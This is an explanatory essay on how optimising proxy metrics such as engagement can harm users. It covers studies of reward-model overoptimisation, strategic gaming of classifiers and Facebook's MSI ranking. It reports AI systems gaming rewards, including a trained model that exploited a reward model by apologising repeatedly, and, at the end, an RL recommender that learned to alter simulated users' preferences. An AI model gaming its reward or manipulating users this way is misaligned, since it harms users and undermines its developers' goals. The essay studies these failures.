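|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.5 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| Best point | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Later | 13.0 | 5.6 | 18.6 |
| End | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout. Total value improves slightly at first, because the feed started with too little revenue and engagement quality, so an early test would have supported the change. Total value then falls well below where it started.

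The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Some omitted attributes do not compete with the objective (faster loading might help both), and real companies often stop short of the maximum. But limited screen space forces trade-offs between posts, and a company that launches every change that raises engagement behaves much like the software in the model.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that, at regular intervals while the system runs, a person looks at the state of the world and either updates the objective, leaves it alone or switches the system off. These checks alone guarantee nothing, because the software could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue between them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the software is efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute missing from the objective only when it puts the freed resources to use.

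The person then chooses the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value gained from a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources that increase uses. In the example, sensitivity is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start it is about 0.13 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.08 for the other two, so revenue and engagement quality are the right attributes to include in the objective. At the best point all four sensitivities equal 0.1, and the person should stop the software. If it kept going, diversity and well-being would become the more sensitive pair and should replace the others in the objective. Each step improves total value as long as the system changes little between reviews.

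They also consider software that holds every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. The software would have to control a long and perhaps unknown list of attributes. Revising the objective is difficult for a similar reason, because the reviewer has to notice that well-being is declining even though it was left out because it was so hard to measure.

### Measuring the rise and fall

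In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how far a learned proxy could be optimised before it failed. Developers of chat assistants train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then optimise the assistant to score highly on it. Asking people to judge the results at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

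They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, just as a feed picks one post from a pool. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the system itself. They measured optimisation pressure with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the system's output has moved from where it started. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Picking one post from a pool of 1,700 would give 6.4.

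As pressure increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gains, and β how quickly they erode. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 the peak is at d = 2.5, or roughly the best of 1,400 answers. Beyond that, choosing from more answers makes the result worse. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than fitting a curve to results already known.

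Larger proxy models and more training data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. Since normal, independent noise can never make value fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the proxy's errors depend on the quality of the answers, which would explain a decline even when the errors have light tails. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want, because it used a model in place of people.

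*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a system directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem. These methods still optimise a proxy, because the preference data stands in for what people want.

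Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback helps, but each round adds less. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that retraining k times during optimisation brings an extra gain of βd log k, so going from 10 rounds to 20 adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

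The 2022 study had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The limit is set by the smaller of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and K, the optimisation pressure. Once K passes log M, extra pressure is wasted or harmful, so K should grow only as fast as log M. More data raises the limit slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true score, √(log M) fitted the results much better than M or √M. For the smallest proxy it was statistically indistinguishable from log M, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. Aouad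 and colleagues compare the process to using noisy comparisons to choose the best of many normal draws, much like picking the top post from 1,000.

These studies all concern language models, and their constants will not carry over to a feed, so a platform would have to measure its own curve.

### Signs that a proxy is failing

To estimate how far a proxy can be pushed, a designer needs a held-out measure, which the system never trains on and nobody uses to decide launches. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgements for this purpose, since a high reward-model score is not enough. For a feed, the measure could be the "worth your time" survey.

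The clearest sign of failure is a proxy that keeps rising while the held-out measure stalls or falls. A designer can look for this before launch by varying how strongly the feed optimises for the proxy. One randomly chosen group of users gets a feed that ranks 10% of the candidate posts, another gets one that ranks 30%, and a third gets one that ranks them all. If the noise is normal and independent, each extra point of proxy score adds the same amount of value, which was half a point in the first table. If going from 30% to all posts adds less value per point than going from 10% to 30%, the relationship is no longer linear, and the designer has some warning before value starts to fall.

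Another sign is that the gains come from a small number of odd items. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The system being trained kept apologising, which inflated its scores, and the training collapsed. The equivalent on a video service might be a rise in watch time that comes mostly from a few hundred nearly identical videos. A quick check is to remove the top 1% of items and recalculate the gain. Staff should also watch some of the removed videos, because a few may be very good.

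If the proxy seems likely to fail, the designer can keep it but optimise for it less strongly. *Embedded Agency* observes that typical outputs avoid extremal failure, which suggests choosing at random from the high-scoring posts instead of always taking the top one. With normal errors, this lowers the expected value modestly, from 2.29 for the best of 1,000 posts to 1.88 for a random choice from the top 1%. With heavy-tailed errors, choosing at random can be better because the feed is less likely to show the post with the largest error.

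## Inferring what users want from what they do

A feed can serve people badly even if nobody games it and the company that runs it wants users to be happy. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preference, but people often do things they would rather not do.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party host to illustrate the problem. A guest eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, so the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it. But the guest may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. A host who only watches how fast the bowls empty can't tell the two cases apart.

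Their paper models this mathematically, with a platform that aims only to maximise its users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour. Leaving out the profit motive shows how much of the harm comes from misreading users.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. The paper calls them system 1 and system 2. It treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants, so welfare here means value to the reflective self. Four quantities describe a user's session:

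| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| v̄ | Value | What an item is worth on average while the reflective self is still interested |
| W | Outside option | What the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes |
| q | Span | The chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more |
| p | Moreishness | The chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self |

If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides, and the user leaves if that self has had enough. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the risk of getting stuck there.

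A session therefore has two phases. At first the reflective self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. After that the user gets nothing from the content and stays only as long as the impulsive self keeps going, which is p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs W in lost time. Adding the phases together gives

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

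welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the user stays away and engagement is zero.

Suppose that v̄ = 3, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The user views five items, gains 2 from each, and leaves with a welfare of 10. A designer could double the session length that the platform records, from five items to ten, by raising either q or p. Raising q to 0.9 would also double welfare, to 20. Raising p to 5/6 would add five unwanted items and reduce welfare to 5.

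### When more engagement means less welfare

The next table keeps the other numbers the same and raises only moreishness:

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 (10/11) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Engagement rises until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, engagement is highest exactly where the user's welfare reaches zero. This could explain why some people who announce they are deleting their accounts had been among the heaviest users.

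Moreishness isn't always bad, because people can also value content they find hard to stop consuming. Suppose v̄ = 3 + p in the example, so that more moreish items are also better. Welfare then peaks at 11.5, when p is about 0.55 and a session lasts about six items. Engagement and welfare rise together up to that point, but then welfare falls to zero as engagement keeps growing to nearly 20 items.

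The paper shows that the most engaging content can differ from the content that is best for users for only two reasons. The more engaging content may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span but less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video. The second can happen even if users have perfect self-control. For example, with p = 0 and W = 1, two items worth 6 each give a welfare of 10, while 20 items worth 1.2 each give only 4.

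Engagement is a good guide to what users want when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Maximising engagement then makes users nearly as well off as they could be.

### Two feeds

A simpler invented example leaves out the two phases and uses the average value of an item over the whole session. Each item leads to another with probability 0.90 in feed A and 0.95 in feed B.

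| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Items per session | 1/(1 − 0.90) = 10 | 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 |
| Value of each item, net of time | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Welfare per session | +2 | −2 |

B gets twice as much engagement as A, although B's users would be better off not opening it. B's items would need to be worth 0.1 each for B to produce as much welfare as A.

The full model shows how B could arise. If v̄ = 3 and W = 1, feed A fits a user who wants four items and then scrolls through six more, since 4 × 2 − 6 = 2. Feed B fits a user who wants six items and then scrolls through another 14, since 6 × 2 − 14 = −2. So B provides more items that people want but also many more that they don't, and users surveyed early in the session might even prefer B.

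A reflective self that foresaw a loss of 2 would never open feed B. Users will stay with B only if they misjudge it or haven't yet noticed that it leaves them worse off. Many may not notice before a launch experiment ends.

### What a designer can do about it

Kleinberg and colleagues advise platforms to find out whether people consume their content mostly on impulse, like chips, or mostly because they value it, like salad, before deciding how much to rely on engagement. Surveys can help even when they get too few answers to rank individual posts. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower the satisfaction users report, the platform should rely on engagement less.

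Session length is informative when combined with data on satisfaction. In the model, if span exceeds moreishness (q > p), satisfaction rises with length among very long sessions. If moreishness is greater, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer. A rise followed by a fall suggests content that is valuable but hard to stop consuming.

A platform can also ask people how much they wanted to view and compare that with how much they viewed. If they wanted five items and viewed nine, the excess of four equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8. But minimising this excess would be a poor objective, since people who never open the app have no excess. Minimising it could also rule out the best feed, because in the earlier example where value rose with moreishness, users still viewed about 1.2 unwanted items per session at the point of highest welfare.

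Some behavioural data also helps. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are a warning sign, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. A platform that measures only what happens within sessions will miss the fall in visitors. The signal is weaker when people arrive through links shared on other services, because they may not have decided to look for the content.

Design changes can serve as experiments. A suggested break gives the reflective self a chance to take over. People who still want more will carry on, so if many leave as soon as a break appears, the content was probably moreish. Autoplay makes it harder for the reflective self to take over, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences depend on the designer being right about how breaks and autoplay affect people, which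 viewing data alone can't establish.

Showing more recommendations gives the reflective self a better choice, but also makes it more likely that one of them will catch the impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% with five thumbnails and 65% with ten. Optimising for engagement usually means showing more options than is best for users, but the paper includes a counterexample in which the user is better off with more options and views less.

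### Choosing between tempting and valuable items

The chips model is about how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, study which item people pick, which matters more on services such as YouTube and Netflix than in a feed where people see each post almost instantly. Each item has an enrichment u, its real value to the user, and a temptation v, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest

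choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ is the weight on enrichment. The options always include something outside the platform. Ratings follow a similar formula with a higher λ, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Temptation can still inflate a rating.

In the following invented example, λ is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
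|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 7 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Online gambling (outside) | 0 | 8 | 6.0 | – |
| Exam revision (outside) | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | – |

If the alternative is gambling, a system that follows ratings recommends the documentary, and the user ignores it and gambles. A system that follows clicks recommends the cat video, which gives the user an enrichment of 1. The science show is the best recommendation, because it is tempting enough that the user chooses it over gambling, and it gives an enrichment of 5. But if the cat video appears next to it, the user picks the cat video and enrichment drops back to 1. Adding an option can therefore harm the user, which could not happen if people always chose what was best for them.

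If a user would otherwise be revising for an exam, a documentary is the best recommendation because the user will ignore it and go back to work. So a designer needs to know what people would be doing otherwise, which a service's logs don't record. Anwar and colleagues suggest asking users in short surveys.

They prove that, with enough information, the best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment in the current round, accounting for the chance that the user goes elsewhere. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this strategy beat recommendations based on clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation alone. When the outside options were worse than the platform's content, click-based recommendations did better than rating-based ones because they kept users away from those options.

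These results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. A further test used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. This test is weak evidence about how real viewers would respond.

### What it costs users to correct the algorithm

Perhaps users could fix the problem themselves by ignoring content they don't want to see more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this would be worth the effort. In one example, a listener wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Her reflective self decides whether to play what the service offers, and her impulsive self determines how long she listens. The service chooses songs to keep her listening for as long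 as possible.

Suppose that a distracting song has a reward of 8 for her and a calm one has a reward of 10, and that too few other users want calm music to influence what the service plays by default. If she always accepts, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses the first distracting song, she gets nothing from it, but the service then switches to calm music and she gets 10 every time after that. Let γ be the weight she puts on the next recommendation relative to the current one. Refusing pays if

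10γ/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ)

which means that γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here must be longer than five recommendations. In general it must exceed r_b/(r_b − r_a), where r_b is the reward from the better item and r_a the reward from the tempting one. If the distracting song were worth 9.5, she would have to look more than 20 recommendations ahead. Users with shorter horizons go along with the algorithm, and their losses keep growing.

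A button for showing disinterest can help, even though clicking it takes some effort, because the listener can make her preference clear without refusing every distracting song. If the effort of a click is set at 0.5 and a distracting song holds her attention twice as long as a calm one, the required horizon drops from 5 to 3.25. If it holds her attention ten times as long, the horizon only drops to 4.85. The button therefore helps less when the distracting song is more tempting. Shirali's result is purely theoretical and assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has correctly worked out how they behave. Platform staff told Partnership on AI that users seldom use such controls.

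### Whether more data would help

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that collecting more behavioural data won't overcome these problems. Impulsive reactions are faster, more frequent and more alike from person to person than considered judgements, so they dominate the data and are easier to predict. As with the overstated heights on dating websites, more of the same data would not correct the error. Better prediction could make matters worse, because the system would get better at producing impulsive reactions.

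People's behaviour also depends on what the system has shown them. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment of 2006, in which participants listened to unknown artists' songs, ranked by number of downloads. Songs that were popular early became more visible and so gained more downloads. A song's popularity varied widely between identical copies of the experiment, and its quality, measured in a control group, predicted its popularity poorly.

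Lerman's paper presents an argument but no new data, and its claim is strongest for clicks and viewing time. Other behaviour, such as whether people come back or what they do when a break appears, can reveal more about what the reflective self wants, and Kleinberg and colleagues' proposals depend on this. Lerman also calls for surveys of people's considered preferences and for studies that follow people over time, so the disagreement is mainly about how much a company can learn from behaviour alone.

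### Evidence of regret and poor self-control

The models assume that people often watch things they don't want to watch. A 2009 study by Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman examined customers of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, who chose films in advance by adding them to a queue. The order in which they rented and returned the discs showed that their viewing differed from their plans. *Recommendation and Temptation* describes a similar case, in which one of its authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

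Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Tromholt in 2016 and by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in 2022, in which researchers persuaded people to stop using social media for a while. They report that people who stopped did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. The chips model predicts this result for a platform that has pushed engagement as far as it can, since its users would then gain nothing overall. But there are other possible explanations, such as people using a service mainly because their friends do. An experiment that removes the whole service cannot show whether the ranking is to blame. Audits of real feeds test the ranking more directly.

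Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's paper *Digital Addiction* also documents self-control problems with social media. Accepting a limit on one's own future use is a useful sign of such a problem, because someone who already used an app exactly as much as they wanted would gain nothing from a limit. The findings also suggest that habit plays a major part in overuse. The chips model leaves out habit because it assumes that users' tastes stay the same however much they view. If heavy use today makes people want more tomorrow, a short experiment will understate the harm.

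None of this shows how much of a typical feed people regret, or which posts they regret. An average over all users may also describe few of them well, because people differ in self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues note that some guests can't resist nuts while others have no trouble with them.

### Is the reflective self always right?

What people say they want can be as misleading as what they do. Someone who adds a four-hour film to their rental queue and never watches it may have chosen it to suit the person they would like to be, or may have failed to predict how tired they would feel on a weekday evening. The plan is a doubtful guide to what they want only in the first case, but the unwatched disc looks the same in both.

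Regret can be mistaken too. A person who spends an evening watching comedy may feel guilty the next morning for not working, even if the rest did them good. Someone else may not regret a habit that is harming them. The answer will also depend on when the platform asks, so a designer should ask more than once, such as straight after a session and again a few days later, and treat disagreement between the answers as a reason for caution.

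Even with perfect measurements, deciding which preferences to serve would require a value judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues openly side with the reflective self, but we cannot prove from the data that a person's plans for the evening should count for more than what she enjoys at the time. Shirali's example avoids part of this difficulty by tying preferences to the occasion. The singer's songs distract the listener while she is working, but they may be what she wants when she is relaxing.

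Anwar and colleagues argue that their system is not paternalistic, because it has to serve one self or the other. They suggest letting users choose at the outset between their system and an engagement-based feed, and predict that users would always choose their system, because they assume that the reflective self makes the choice. A choice made at sign-up would favour the reflective self, just as one made late at night would favour the impulsive self. Letting people set a preference in advance and change it later, perhaps after a short delay, would give both selves some say, but setting the length of the delay again requires a judgement about which self to trust.

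## Anticipating how people will game or adapt to the metric

The past data a designer uses to check a proxy comes mostly from people who had no reason to score well on it. Once software uses the proxy to decide who gets a loan or whose posts get seen, people have a reason to score well, and some will change their behaviour. The designer can predict some of these changes.

### The cost of a higher score

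*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that pupils do better if their parents own many books. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads. The paper models this as a game in which an institution publishes a rule for accepting people, and each person, knowing the rule, may spend money or effort to change their data. The institution wants to judge people correctly on their original data, while each person wants to be accepted without spending more than acceptance is worth to them.

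*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of the game in which acceptance is worth 1. Suppose each point of score that a person fakes reduces their benefit by 0.1, and people with a true score of at least 60 are qualified. If the threshold is 60, someone with a true score of 53 will fake seven points, because they still come out 0.3 ahead. Someone with 45 won't fake the 15 points they need, because they would lose 1.5 to gain 1. So anyone less than 10 points short will fake the difference.

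The institution can respond by raising the threshold to 70. This stops unqualified people, who would now have to fake more than 10 points. But someone with an honest score of 62 has to spend 0.8 to get in, leaving a net benefit of only 0.2.

Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the average cost that qualified people would have to pay to get in. If their true scores are spread evenly between 60 and 100, the results are:

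| Threshold | Who gets in, by true score | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Above 50 | 0 |
| 65 | Above 55 | 0.03 |
| 70 | Above 60 | 0.125 |
| 80 | Above 70 | 0.5 |

A threshold of 80 has no advantage over 70, since it rejects qualified people and puts a greater burden on the others. Between 60 and 70, there is a trade-off between accuracy and burden. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, an institution can't improve on the accuracy of the ordinary threshold without increasing the burden. They think the right compromise depends on the setting.

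The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose that raising a score by one point costs 0.2 for people in a poorer group. With the threshold at 70, qualified members of that group who score below 65 remain excluded, and a person who scores 66 bears a cost of 0.8 instead of 0.4. Milli and colleagues show that such gaps can widen as the institution becomes more accurate, and illustrate this with American credit-score data.

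To use this approach, a designer has to estimate what faking costs. Hardt and colleagues used data on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, to test how much it matters if that estimate is wrong. Their method beat a standard classifier even when the cost estimates were quite inaccurate and there was only a little gaming. However, they modelled the spammers' reactions rather than observing them.

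### Faking and improving

A pupil who studies until their true score rises from 55 to 62 has also reacted to the threshold, but in a way the school should welcome. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, argue that not all effort to raise a score is gaming. In their model, people divide their effort among several actions, and the evaluator's rule influences which actions they choose.

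Suppose an hour of study raises a pupil's test mark by 3 and her essay mark by 2, while an hour of memorising past papers raises only the test mark, by 5. If the essay counts w times as much as the test, an hour of study is worth 3 + 2w and an hour of memorising is worth 5, so studying is worth more when w is above 1. But if an hour spent arranging to cheat raises the test mark by 4 and the essay mark by 3, cheating is worth more than studying whatever positive weights the school chooses. The school then has to make cheating harder or measure something else.

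*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a choice between manipulation, which is easier but may fail, and improvement, which is harder but reliable. People close to the threshold always prefer manipulation. Those further away improve if improvement is easy enough, and otherwise manipulate or do nothing. Moving the threshold changes who chooses each option, but the overall pattern depends on how hard and how effective the two options are relative to each other. This suggests that cheaper tutoring could encourage more honest effort than changing the pass mark.

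### When predictions change the data

People can also react to a prediction without trying to improve their score. A bank that considers a borrower risky will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Some performative predictions turn out wrong because people act on them, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app has described as clear.

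Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce when the model is in use. The model's performative risk is its average error on that data:

PR(θ) = average of loss(Z, θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower error when each is tested on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's behaviour doesn't change too sharply with the model and the loss function is suitably curved.

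Their example of a biased coin shows that stable and optimal models can differ. In a version with videos, 60% of users would watch a comedy and 40% a news report if the model had no influence. The model predicts 50% + θ for comedy and 50% − θ for news, and these predictions raise the true comedy figure by a quarter of θ and lower the news figure by the same amount. At θ = 0.133, the model is stable because it predicts that 63.3% will watch the comedy, and that many do. At θ = 0.2, it predicts 70% but only 65% watch. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.230 against 0.232, because more lopsided behaviour is easier to predict.

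Even the "optimal" model is optimal only for prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways to reduce a model's prediction error. Learning fits the model to people as they are, while steering moves people towards behaviour the model can predict more accurately. The paper compares stable models to echo chambers, since the data a stable model produces will never contradict it.

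A stable model can even be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves this with examples like the following. A model with a single setting θ has a loss of θ²/2 − θz on data z, and people respond to the model so that z = 0.75θ. Retraining on any given z sets θ equal to z, so each round shrinks θ by a quarter, moving it toward the stable model at zero. But once people have responded to a model, its loss is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so each round of retraining makes the model worse.

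Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, applies the idea to watch time. A video's average watch time is s + βf, where s is the video's appeal, f is its predicted watch time, and β is the strength of the feedback that arises because the platform promotes videos with high predictions more. If s is 2 minutes and β is 0.5, successive predictions might be 2, 3 and 3.5 minutes, eventually settling at s/(1 − β), or 4 minutes. The final prediction is correct, but half of the watch time comes from the platform's promotion.

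If β is the same for every video, the stable predictions still rank videos by their own appeal. But suppose a second video has an appeal of 1.5 minutes and a β of 0.7, perhaps because it does especially well at the top of the screen. Its prediction settles at 5 minutes, so it ranks above the first video, which has more appeal.

Hardt shows how to undo this. For the first video, dividing the second change in the predictions (0.5) by the first (1) gives β = 0.5, and 3 − 0.5 × 2 recovers the appeal of 2 minutes. The method fails if appeal or feedback is changing for other reasons, and the paper is theoretical and does not test it on a platform. Even a correct value of s would describe only what holds people's attention, which may be temptation rather than quality.

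### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed is the best-documented case of people adapting to a ranking formula. Much of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described them.

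In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people's well-being, and said that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. The documents show that the company was also responding to a decline in likes, comments and reshares through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using the service.

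The new metric was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a report for CNN Business, Facebook put the first version together in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to predict how much each would encourage people to post. The points for the first half of 2018 were:

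| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different figures for events, with 5 points for replying to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP.) A comment of about five words could count as significant. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

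The survey had found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and the multipliers reflected this. But the points did not depend on a comment's content. Before the multiplier, ten likes and ten angry comments earned 310 points, while a hundred likes earned 100.

MSI did part of what Facebook wanted. It slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Users also found posts from close connections more trustworthy and meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, but Metz cites an internal note that time spent looking at the News Feed rose. In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

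That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's videos and articles about animals or self-care struggled to spread. Peretti had a commercial interest, since the company's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook memo in November found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the same was true of 13 other publishers. The memo predicted that some publishers would exploit this in ways that harmed their audiences.

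Political parties had adapted as well. Facebook researchers reported internally in April 2019 that a Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its tone. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but this followed clashes over Catalan independence, so it is weak evidence of the algorithm's effect.

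Unlike the parents with unread books, the publishers and parties didn't need to fake anything, because the comments could be real and the formula counted them as meaningful.

Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes. One was to remove a boost for posts predicted to attract comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health information in the spring of 2020, after tests suggested that it reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By then, the metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), had itself become a goal. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content.

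The anger reaction started at 5 points, like the other emojis. Facebook later cut it to 1.5, and in September 2020 announced internally that it would soon count for nothing. Metz quotes a planning document showing that staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". These changes did not address angry comments, which could still earn far more points than an emoji.

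Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Another spokeswoman told CNN that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because the feed had already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had run three tests before the launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to limit the damage. Stone's reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address the narrower claim in the internal memos, that the formula rewarded outrage and that publishers and parties had noticed. Tests before launch could easily have missed this, because publishers had not yet had time to adapt.

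### Rage bait and bought engagement

Individual creators have the same incentive as publishers. Rage bait, which is content designed to make people angry enough to respond, works best where replies have a high weight. X has cut the weight on replies since 2023, so an angry reply counts for less there if the other weights have stayed the same.

Fake accounts can supply engagement without any real reaction to a post. Suppose a seller charges 1 cent for a fake like and 10 cents for a fake comment. Under Facebook's 2018 points, a dollar would buy 100 points' worth of likes or 300 points' worth of comments. A multiplier of 0.3 for strangers would reduce these to 30 and 90, but the buyer would still choose comments. A designer should therefore compare each action's weight with the cost of faking it, as well as with what the action indicates about a post.

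Facebook's staff tried to remove some of this activity from their own metric. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an internal document with a plan to stop counting engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments. In another document, staff ask whether comments consisting of a sticker should count for less.

### Algorithms that change their users

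A recommender can raise engagement by changing what its users like, as well as by finding things they already like. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the balanced news articles she sees, so ten of them get 3 clicks on average. She clicks on only 10% of partisan articles at first, but after seeing two of them her taste shifts and she clicks on 50%. Ten partisan articles then get an average of 0.2 + 4 = 4.2 clicks. A system that maximises only the chance of the next click will choose balanced news, whereas one that maximises total clicks over time may learn to change her taste.

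In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) tested a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, on a simple media recommendation task with simulated users. The algorithm learned to recommend content that changed the users' preferences. The paper calls this user tampering and argues that remedies for similar kinds of tampering would not work against it.

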